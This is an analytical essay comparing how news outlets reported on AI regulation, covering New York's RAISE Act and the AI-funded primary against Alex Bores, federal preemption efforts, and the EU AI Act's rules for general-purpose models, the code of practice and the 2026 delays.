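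Donors who favour regulation spent more. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes the result as a "draw" between Anthropic and OpenAI. AInauten, a digest that summarised the story, split the total into $19.26 million from pro-Bores committees with ties to Anthropic and $8.15 million from Leading the Future. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* put all AI spending at about $20 million, which is inconsistent with those figures unless it left out some groups or late spending. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent in the AP count that AInauten cited.

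Bores lost even though more AI money was probably spent for him than against him. Lasher also had Nadler's backing and, according to NOTUS, $10 million of support from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. NOTUS nonetheless called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, which is true in that the candidate it opposed lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results" and turned to Lasher's record as a legislator. That record matters because Bores's defeat is a defeat for AI regulation only if Lasher opposes such regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections, in which "pro-innovation" groups spent about $22 million and "pro-safety" ones nearly $28 million. Those labels frame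 an apparently neutral count of spending as innovation versus safety.

Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) presented the contest as a quarrel within the industry, while other outlets called it a proxy war between AI companies. Both descriptions overstate how neatly the companies lined up. Leading the Future's money came from executives and investors, and OpenAI itself had praised the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. WAMC quoted the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calling the law "a real step towards forging a national standard". Someone who read only about the proxy war would assume that OpenAI wanted the law gone. However, Lehane was praising the softened version, and the company's public support does not show what its president hopes to achieve with his own donations.

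Money is central to the story when it may explain a law's wording or is meant to influence future laws. Bores argued that the attack on him would deter other legislators, and a committee with more than $100 million can hardly have spent $8 million on one primary just to affect one seat. The Public Press looked at how money might have shaped the law's text. It reported that in the weeks before Hochul's deadline, a group supported by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Gounardes told the paper that sponsors "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that the governor's office could not be persuaded to depart from California's approach.

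This evidence shows that concessions followed pressure, but it does not establish that donations bought them. The Public Press relayed New York Times reports that an investor who backed Leading the Future helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, and that Bores had co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000. Since Bores's side had helped her raise money too, donations alone would not explain the concessions. Hochul had also said she wanted consistency with California, a reason that many companies and some regulators would accept on its merits.

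Election reporters had less reason to describe the law and mentioned it only as a motive for the spending against Bores. The Washington Examiner attributed that spending to "his work on AI regulations", and the AP report in Newsday to his "legislation regulating artificial intelligence". A voter could not tell from either phrase whether $8 million went to punish the author of a ban or of a reporting requirement. One sentence could have explained that Bores's bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and that the governor had removed that provision. The removal matters because the committee was still spending in June 2026, after the provision that developers had most reason to fear was gone.

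### The "patchwork" argument and federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that fifty legislatures will produce a patchwork. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so it would have to meet many definitions and deadlines at once, and the strictest state would in effect set national policy. Opponents usually propose preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In September 2026 a White House official made this argument to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, writing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation".

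Congress has so far declined to act on the argument. The House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order could not cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

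Reporters often wrote as if the order had blocked state AI laws. Three days after the signing, WAMC said that it "precludes states from issuing AI regulations". Eleven months later, StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) described it as "banning states from enforcing their laws", even though the article was about New York preparing to enforce one. Axios described the order better, as "aiming to override" state laws. Spangler explained the task force and its purpose. Gizmodo reported that legal experts interviewed by Axios thought the order relied on a strange reading of the Constitution's limits on state interference with trade, although Gizmodo's headline predicted a collision.

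Much of the coverage presented the constitutional question as a quarrel between two politicians. The day after the order, and a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bloomberg Law ran *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* called the signing "defiant", though Hochul had just rewritten the act to resemble another state's law, which is roughly what someone worried about a patchwork of state laws would ask for. Hochul encouraged the idea of a quarrel, and by September she was calling Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

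Comparing the two laws tests the argument, at least for frontier models. New York and California use the same compute threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical incident. They differ on the normal reporting deadline (72 hours in New York, 15 days in California), the maximum fine, and New York's registration and fees. These differences don't create a conflict, because a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York's law also lets the new office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, which none of the five reports on the signing mentioned.

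Lawyers came closer to making this comparison than most reporters did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* told clients that the amendment might make it easier to comply in several states. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* used the same facts to support the complaint, calling the law "another unique state standard" in tension with federal efforts to avoid a "fragmented patchwork". It also said that the central duty to publish a framework uses "the same language" as California's. That slightly overstates the similarity, since New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk.

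Among journalists, the Public Press supplied the best test of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws with its 95 percent figure for the overlap between the two states' laws, but it used the figure for a different purpose. It presented the overlap as proof that lobbyists, having failed to get a single national standard from Washington, had got something almost as good from two states. If that is right, the patchwork complaint is weak for frontier laws, partly because of the industry's own efforts. Spangler called New York's law "similar to one passed in California" near the top of his article and printed the White House's phrase "conflicting state laws" near the end, but did not point out that the first statement casts doubt on the second.

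The overlap does not fully answer the argument. The executive order targeted state AI laws of every kind, and New York's alone include separate rules on chatbots, intimate images and AI-generated actors in advertisements. The frontier laws could also diverge, because New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. A third law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and will show whether states keep copying one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed a practical remedy short of preemption, in which states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

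The next attempt at preemption is a congressional draft called the Great American AI Act. In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it, and StateScoop reported in November that it was still a discussion draft.

### Preparations in autumn 2026

On 21 September Hochul introduced Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as deputy director and first full-time employee of DIGIT, the New York office that will administer the law. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit called ASSET to enforce the law.

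Newsday's summary of its article on the first announcement went further than the article. The summary, a page description that search engines and social media display, reads that the state "could also require safeguards like an AI 'kill switch'", and attributes this to the governor. In the article, Spangler wrote that the state could "investigate" such safeguards. The law does not require companies to build a shutdown switch. The New York State Senate text lets the office make rules to carry out the law and add requirements to report or publish information, so forcing companies to install a switch would probably take new legislation. The term "kill switch" had already misled people about SB 1047, although that bill did have a shutdown clause.

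Local radio simplified the law differently. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) told listeners in Jamestown that the guidelines would apply "come November", but only registration opened then. The remaining duties begin in January, and the most important one requires a company to follow a framework it writes itself.

The portal led to a business story and a civil-liberties story within two days. Chip Dispatch, which covers the semiconductor trade, focused on who pays and how much, putting "$1M fines" in its headline and naming OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. It mentioned the fine beside the deadline, which suggests that a company could owe $1 million for registering late, but the specific penalty for that is $1,000 a day.

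Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) presented the same event as a matter of the public's right to know. Its full headline ends by saying that the law "Keeps the Reports From the Public", which is correct because New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, as California does. The article also gave both thresholds and quoted the definition of catastrophic risk, more than any of the five reports of the signing did. The headline leaves out how much will be public: the frameworks, a report on each new model, a list of registered companies and, from 2028, an annual summary of incidents without company names. A civil-liberties story should also address one argument for secrecy, which is that a detailed account of how someone stole a model could help others steal one.

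Outlets had even more angles to choose from when they covered James's unit, because it will handle much besides frontier models. StateScoop wrote about AI safety and oversight, explained the RAISE Act's duties and described the unit alongside California's new audit system. A local site in the Finger Lakes region ran *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) led with the registration deadline. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) treated the unit as part of a national trend that its readers would have to manage.

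The headline about scams was accurate. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) listed data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety as the unit's concerns. Scams were also relevant to readers in the Finger Lakes, many of whom will receive a fraudulent call, while few will ever train a frontier model. But the headline left out that the state was about to start policing the largest AI developers, and EconoTimes' headline didn't mention that the same lawyers will pursue scammers.

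## The making of the EU AI Act: how European newspapers reported the rules for general-purpose models

### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission designed the AI Act to regulate what people do with AI. Its April 2021 proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most other uses faced few rules or none. General-purpose models are hard to classify this way, because a developer can't know whether customers will use a model to rank applicants or to write poems.

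National governments had begun working on rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, and the draft they agreed in December 2022 contained a clause on them. ChatGPT's popularity still surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of "foundation models", the usual term that year for what the final law calls general-purpose models. Spain, which chaired the governments' side in the second half of 2023, then proposed a two-tier compromise. It would have set basic transparency and documentation duties for every foundation model and heavier duties for some models used at scale, according to *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* by Open Future, a think tank that had asked for something similar.

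Negotiators agreed on two tiers late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the result as a "parallel governance track", because the rules for models run beside the older rules for uses. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to:

- write technical documentation for regulators and keep it up to date;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
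- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this tier by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also add other models. Developers of models in this tier must also test them, partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Free and open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

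### One joint paper, two kinds of report

The talks on these rules broke down a month before the deal, when Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting on Friday 10 November. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* attributed the walkout to France and Germany, which wanted to retract the proposed approach to foundation models. The German trade service Table.Media (2023), in the first of several November reports headed *AI Act*, wrote that the Spanish chair had no clear mandate to negotiate. Both explanations can be true, since a chair loses its mandate when large governments withdraw their support.

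By 19 November several newsrooms had obtained a joint paper from France, Germany and Italy. The three governments wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would write model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails.

Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), reported from Berlin, described the three governments' paper as an agreement that "is expected to accelerate negotiations", without saying who expected this. *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), from Euractiv, a news site specialising in EU affairs, described the same paper as a push against binding obligations. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) combined both descriptions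 in its headline, which also described the governments as "ditching" Parliament's version.

| Report | What the governments are doing, in the headline | People quoted | Sanctions, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Reaching an agreement | Volker Wissing, German digital minister, then Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry, both for | None at first, possible later |
| Euractiv | Pushing for "mandatory self-regulation" | An unnamed Parliament official, against | None at first, possible after systematic breaches |
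| Brussels Signal | Reaching an agreement and "ditching" Parliament's | Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green negotiator, against | A voluntary code instead of sanctions |

Reuters correctly reported an agreement, but it was only among the three governments. The report quoted nobody outside the German government, so its readers would not have learned that Parliament objected. The prediction about speed also looked poor a week later, when Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that negotiators had left another meeting on 27 November without progress on the question.

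Reuters covered the substance best, though. It explained what model cards would contain, reported that a governance body could check them, and named no winner. But it did not challenge Wissing's argument that Europe would reach "the top AI league" only by regulating how people use AI, not the technology itself. The report gave no basis for this prediction about competitiveness.

"Mandatory self-regulation" was an effective talking point because it sounded both strict and lenient, and reporters struggled to paraphrase it. Brussels Signal called it "voluntary", which left out the mandatory half. The German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no means of imposing sanctions. Going by the passages Reuters quoted, that was too harsh, since a public body could have checked the model cards and penalties could have followed.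 But neither step was guaranteed, so a company that ignored its code would have risked little at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* put it well in saying that the governments wanted to give companies some leeway on sanctions.

Writers outside Brussels tended to describe the paper by its effect on the draft law. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* warned that a key part of the Act could be "watered down". That is a fair description relative to Parliament's text. But the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for models, so a writer comparing the two-tier plan with that proposal could as easily have called the plan an expansion.

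Euractiv attributed the most quotable reaction, "This is a declaration of war", to an unnamed Parliament official, while GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) attributed it to a member of Parliament speaking to Politico. The same person may have spoken to both Euractiv and Politico, but an official doesn't have the authority of an elected member, and GZERO's readers would think a politician had said it. GZERO also explained that the dispute mattered in practice because the three countries could form the core of a blocking minority among the governments. They had more than enough population for one and needed only a fourth government to join them.

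### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the national champions

Many accounts explained the governments' position by pointing to two start-ups. Mistral, founded in Paris in early 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German company with money from SAP and Bosch, both built foundation models and had connections in government. Fortune (2023) made the link most directly. It joked that the German and French governments were being "nice to U.S. tech firms for once", then pointed to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha and to Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The article used a strategy frame, but it also gave one of the clearest explanations of the policy. It wrote that under the three governments' plan, the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

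French newspapers took a closer interest in Mistral, a French company. In October, Le Monde (2023) reported that Mistral, President Emmanuel Macron and the industry lobby Numeum had all warned about the risks of regulating general-purpose models. On 11 December, three days after the deal, Le Figaro (2023) wrote that part of the hope for a "sovereign" European AI rested on Mistral's founders and their roughly twenty employees. The company had just raised €385 million. When the newspaper asked Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, whether he could have founded the company in California, he asked why anyone would leave Paris. Investors had negotiated the funding round before the deal, so it is weak evidence of the rules' eventual effect. Still, it would have been a good moment to ask Mensch how the agreed text compared with what his company had feared.

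The French press also published views opposed to Mistral's. In late November, Le Monde (2023) ran an opinion article that opposed the three governments and warned of a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents from unregulated foundation models.

German trade coverage paid more attention to organised industry. In a photo caption in its report on the walkout, Table.Media said European companies were lagging in AI and feared the Act would slow them down. Four days later it reported that the main German and French employers' federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules. It said in its headline on the joint paper that the three capitals "only want self-commitment". At the end of the month it covered German data protection authorities, who sided with Parliament against their own government. Together, the four reports showed that Germany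 was divided, which the Reuters report from Berlin did not.

Brussels reporting paid less attention to the companies. Euractiv and Agence Europe concentrated on which institution had acted, when the next meeting was and what the paper proposed, as one would expect from outlets whose readers work on the law. These contrasts come from about a dozen items, several of them short, so they illustrate the national differences without showing how large they are.

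The national-champion explanation fits France and Germany well. According to IAPP, the two governments openly argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. The French think tank Ifri later wrote, in *L'Intelligence artificielle* (2024), that "behind" its defence of innovation Paris wanted to secure Mistral's growth, though that motive was already public. The explanation fits Italy less well, because it had no start-up of similar standing. It can also overstate the strength of two small firms. Verfassungsblog wrote of pressure from "big European AI companies" such as Mistral, which had a very small staff at the time. BDI and MEDEF represented a much larger part of the economy.

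The governments' motive also doesn't show whether they were right. The German digital association Bitkom, which backed the joint paper, objected that a model's size doesn't measure its risk and that developers can't foresee everything others will build on their models. Newsom made the same argument about size when he vetoed California's SB 1047 ten months later. Bitkom also predicted that the European rules would drive companies and experts abroad, and opponents of the California bill made a similar prediction about that bill. The argument about size deserved an answer, but reporters who attributed the dispute to lobbying had little reason to look for one.

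Campaigners rejected the idea that regulation and innovation were in conflict. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), the organisation's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called it a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had peddled for years. The Italian news agency ANSA put the phrase directly under the headline of *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), although it also summarised the governments' reasons. In a Euronews opinion article on 6 December, Baracchi Bonvicini (2023) warned that failure to agree would be one of the EU's biggest lobbying scandals. Readers in late November could therefore find ministers asserting a trade-off between innovation and regulation and campaigners denying it, but both groups discussed the rules in terms of that trade-off.

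The final deal made the dispute look somewhat less important. Probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had been trained with more than 10^25 operations at the time, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha fell into the tier with lighter rules. A commentary in Table.Media's *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) argued on 13 December that the two-tier rules would benefit European start-ups and did not harm Aleph Alpha. The three governments also got part of what they had proposed, because developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, although the duties themselves are binding.

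### Risks and rights in four Spanish newspapers

The November dispute lasted about a month and concerned one part of a long law. Finding out whether newspapers generally set regulation against innovation requires a count over a longer period, which Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez made for Spain. They collected 306 items that mentioned the Act in El País, El Mundo, El Español and El Diario between January 2020 and August 2024. They then removed duplicates and fragments, but it is unclear whether the 306 includes the removed items.

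Software suggested codes for each passage, and the researchers checked them by hand. They used 58 themes and nine tones. Their main measure, "groundedness", is the number of passages with a given theme. A passage can have several themes and an article can have many passages, so a long feature counts for more than a short news item.

| Theme | Passages |
|---|---|
| Risks | 488 |
| Legal implications, including comparison with data protection law | 473 |
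| Human rights, rule of law and user protection | 450 |
| Ethics and governance | 439 |
| Challenges, disagreements and controversies | 319 |
| Benefits and opportunities | 247 |
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | 206 |
| Corporate lobbying | 79 |
| Digital activism | 62 |
| Digital sovereignty | 40 |
| Existential or philosophical risk | 32 |

Risks appeared about twice as often as benefits, and rights nearly as often as risks, which suggests that the newspapers did not mostly weigh protection against progress. Most of the risks were familiar ones, such as breaches of privacy, biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. Existential or philosophical risk made up less than 1 percent of the 3,965 theme codings. Some of the law's negotiators were also more concerned with immediate risks. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Le Monde in October 2023 that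 big companies gain from talk of distant existential risks because it draws attention away from immediate problems.

The lead for risks probably comes partly from the Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. A reporter who neutrally explained its categories would have to write about risk several times, so a high count doesn't show that the newspapers were alarmed. The tone was mixed, with 1,094 passages coded as critical and 1,056 as positive.

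Companies' lobbying got 79 passages and digital activism, mostly the work of digital rights groups, got 62. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that coverage leaned towards corporate perspectives. But the gap is 17 passages across four newspapers and more than four years, and a passage about lobbying can be hostile to the lobbyists. The activism total also doesn't show how much the newspapers differed, since El Diario often quoted rights groups and El Español did not mention any.

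A second measure, density, counts a theme's links to other themes that appear in the same passages. Lobbying had 34 links, the most of any theme, and activism had two, which would mean that journalists connected companies to nearly every aspect of the law and mentioned activists in isolation. But the figure for activism is hard to accept, because the study lists three themes that shared passages with it: human rights, interference in elections, and ethics. The researchers also interpret rare pairings at length. Lobbying appeared with risks in nine passages, and activism with human rights in eight, both below the 15 that the researchers had set as the minimum for a meaningful association.

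They report 100 percent agreement between coders, reached after several rounds of discussion and changes to the codebook. This shows that the coders resolved their differences. Unlike the kappa of 0.84 in the mpox study, it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would have chosen the same code.

The study also partly records how newspapers received the December deal. The theme of a historic agreement that made the EU a leading regulator appeared in 176 passages, and the researchers also coded 95 of these as positive. Spain had chaired the negotiations, which may have encouraged the praise. On 9–10 December, El País quoted the digital rights network EDRi as "surprised and disappointed", though the campaigner it quoted most worked on facial recognition, not general-purpose models. Only 49 of the study's 3,334 tone codings were educational or explanatory, so Spanish readers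 may have learned that the Act was historic and controversial but little about what it required.

The researchers write in their conclusion that tension between regulation and innovation was a recurring theme, but they publish no count of the passages about it. Some may be among the 319 on challenges and disagreements, and others among those on benefits. The Spanish evidence therefore counts against the belief that the trade-off dominated coverage, but it gives no reason to think it was rare.

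### The newspapers that Brussels reads

An earlier, smaller study suggests the opposite. *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tolepbergen, 2023), a master's thesis at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, compares 18 European Commission texts with 53 articles from the Financial Times, Politico, The Economist and Reuters. EU decision-makers named these outlets in surveys as the most influential. The stated period is 2018 to 2022, though some of the cited articles are from 2023. All of the articles predate the November dispute.

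Tolepbergen coded Entman's four elements separately in each text, then used a clustering program to find which ones tended to occur together. The Commission's texts fell into three frames. All of them mentioned AI's benefits and favoured regulation as a way to promote innovation, on the argument that rules would build public trust and so help European companies compete.

The articles fell into four frames. Only one frame, with six articles, mentioned AI's benefits as part of the problem to be solved. The other three started from AI's harms. Two of the four frames added that the EU should not rush, since badly planned rules might cause problems too, including stifled innovation. These two frames covered 31 of the 53 articles, or 58 percent, by the thesis's article counts, but 49 percent by its summary table, which swaps the shares of two of the four frames.

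These two figures are the best numerical support for the view that European coverage set regulation against innovation, but both probably overstate it. "Don't rush" also covered articles raising concerns about vague definitions or weak enforcement, and one calling for a pause on facial recognition to protect human rights. Some of the articles were about British hospitals or banks and only loosely related to the EU's plans. Tolepbergen lists "heavy-handed" and "innovation-killing" among the media's keywords, but these words described how the United States saw the EU's approach. One person did all the coding and checked it again after two weeks.

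Two other studies cover more of Europe but address this question in less detail. The European Science-Media Hub's *Monitoring Generative Artificial Intelligence for Science Communication* (2024) examined online news in all 27 member states from January 2023 to 10 February 2024, a period that includes both the dispute and the deal. It found strong agreement among the people involved, including technology experts and policymakers, that AI needed regulation. The Hub belongs to the European Parliament, which had an interest in that result. Agreement that AI needs regulation also doesn't imply agreement that the law should cover general-purpose models.

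Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, combined automated language analysis with close reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed the risks of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and during the making of the Act. They found that these sources emphasized cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale. Of these, only computing power has much to do with the economic race that ministers invoked in November 2023. But because the study concerns the discussion of risk, one would expect it to find more about danger than about lost growth. Its main findings also combine policy documents with news, so they don't show what newspapers alone emphasized.

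The Spanish and Brussels results may differ because the newspapers have different readers. The Financial Times and Politico write largely for people with a professional interest in regulation, who want to know what it will cost. El País and El Diario write for the general public, who are more likely to encounter AI through facial recognition cameras. The trade-off may therefore have been most visible in the outlets that policymakers read, which would explain why people in Brussels remember it as the main story. This is a guess, because nobody has coded both kinds of newspaper with the same codebook.

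The Spanish data don't show how newspapers covered the Act in France, Germany or Italy, where governments had taken the other side and, in two of the three, had a company to defend. They also don't separate coverage of the rules for general-purpose models from coverage of the rest of the Act, because the researchers searched for the Act by name and so collected articles about police cameras and hiring software along with those about ChatGPT. The samples are also small. The Commission's research centre counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European media between January 2022 and July 2025 (JRC, 2025), though only some of them concern the law. A fairer test of the November dispute would take articles from October to December 2023 in the three countries' main newspapers and code each one for whether it presented rules on models as harmful to innovation, and whether it included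 anyone who disagreed.

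## The EU rules in force: coverage of the code of practice, calls for delay and enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the meantime, companies had to decide whether to sign a voluntary code of practice, and some campaigned to postpone the law.

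### Who signed the code, and what they signed

The Act sets out developers' duties briefly, and the code, published on 10 July 2025, details how to meet them. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers promise to avoid piracy sites when gathering training data and to respect copyright owners' decisions to opt out. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They promise to write a plan for managing systemic risks, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, seek outside evaluation and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

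Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey the Act. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. However, the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) points out that signatories are not legally presumed to comply.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, for the website Tech Policy Press, that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's company xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

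Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice got more coverage than the code itself. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The line appeared in The Verge, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Euronews's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), TechCrunch's *Meta refuses to sign EU’s AI code of practice* (Iyer, 2025) and The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Reuters's headline put Microsoft, which was likely to sign, before Meta.

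Kaplan also claimed that the code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Reporters could have checked this by comparing the two texts. The code does specify steps that the Act doesn't spell out, such as seeking outside evaluators, so Meta had some basis for the complaint. But "overreach" is an odd word for the code, because no company has to sign it and Meta was free to comply with the Act in another way.

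The Decoder's short report gave the positions of Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but none of the code's requirements. It also called the Act "planned", almost a year after it had come into force. The Australian site Cyber Daily's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice, refuses to sign* (2025) was more informative, naming rules on pirated training data, documentation and opt-outs in its second sentence. The trade association IAPP went through all three chapters when the code came out, before Meta refused to sign. In this small group of reports, coverage of who was signing displaced coverage of the code's contents after Meta's refusal.

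Framing the dispute as a choice between innovation and safety made it look simpler than it was. xAI accepted the safety rules but objected to the rest, including the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. Authors' and publishers' groups had the opposite complaint about copyright. According to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025), they thought the EU rules would be ineffective unless developers had to name specific datasets or domains.

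### "Stop the clock"

In early July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The Decoder attributed the request to "European AI companies", but many of the signatories were manufacturers and other businesses that mainly use AI. These businesses had more to fear from the rules on high-risk uses, while Mistral also had to follow the rules on models.

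Reuters reported that a Commission spokesperson replied to calls for delay by saying there would be no "stop the clock", no "grace period" and no "pause". The statement was emphatic, but the Act already gave model developers a year without enforcement, and four months later the Commission itself proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

The companies' claim that the Act would make Europe fall behind spread further than their request. The Decoder reported Kaplan's warning that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies, but included no reply to it. A year later, the Euronews explainer *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) attributed a similar claim to "the industry", which said that companies would have to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi estimated that, in practice, some advanced models might reach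 the EU a few weeks later than other markets. He gave no source for the estimate, but readers could at least check it against release dates.

His argument for accepting that drawback was weaker. He wrote that Europeans could trust, "at least in theory", that any AI model available in the EU is safe to use. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a model's availability there shows only that nobody has removed it.

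McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an AP report on the new powers published by Fortune, stated without attribution that the EU was "a distant third" in the AI race, behind the United States and China. American companies were ahead before any of the Act's duties for models applied, so those duties can't have caused the original gap, although they could widen it.

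American officials had made a similar argument to the companies', most prominently in Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. In the reports from summer 2026, they complained more about money. Soares quoted President Trump accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google. But the fine was for breaking a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act.

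The Commission and civil society groups rarely responded directly to the claim about falling behind, and instead discussed how to enforce the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told companies that the code was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP. Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission before August 2026 asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement should also cover fundamental rights, not just cyberattacks and loss of control.

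Not all businesses wanted lighter regulation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares's publication that Europe had responded to the first autonomous AI intrusion with "silence".

### What the EU postponed

The Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and national governments approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

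| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels and marks for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; existing systems have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
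| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

Campaigners for a delay got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) accurately described the change as a delay to "some high-risk AI obligations". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned that it would be "a mistake" to see the amendment as a broad pause.

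The technology site Hyperight blurred the distinction in the headline of its *EU AI Act Update*, which read in part "Implementation Deadlines Pushed to 2027 and 2028". The article itself described a delay only for high-risk systems. But it also reported that the new dates "will now take effect", although governments had only agreed their negotiating position and Parliament still had to accept the dates. None of these three sources is a newspaper, so they don't show how often the national press told readers that Europe was delaying its whole AI law.

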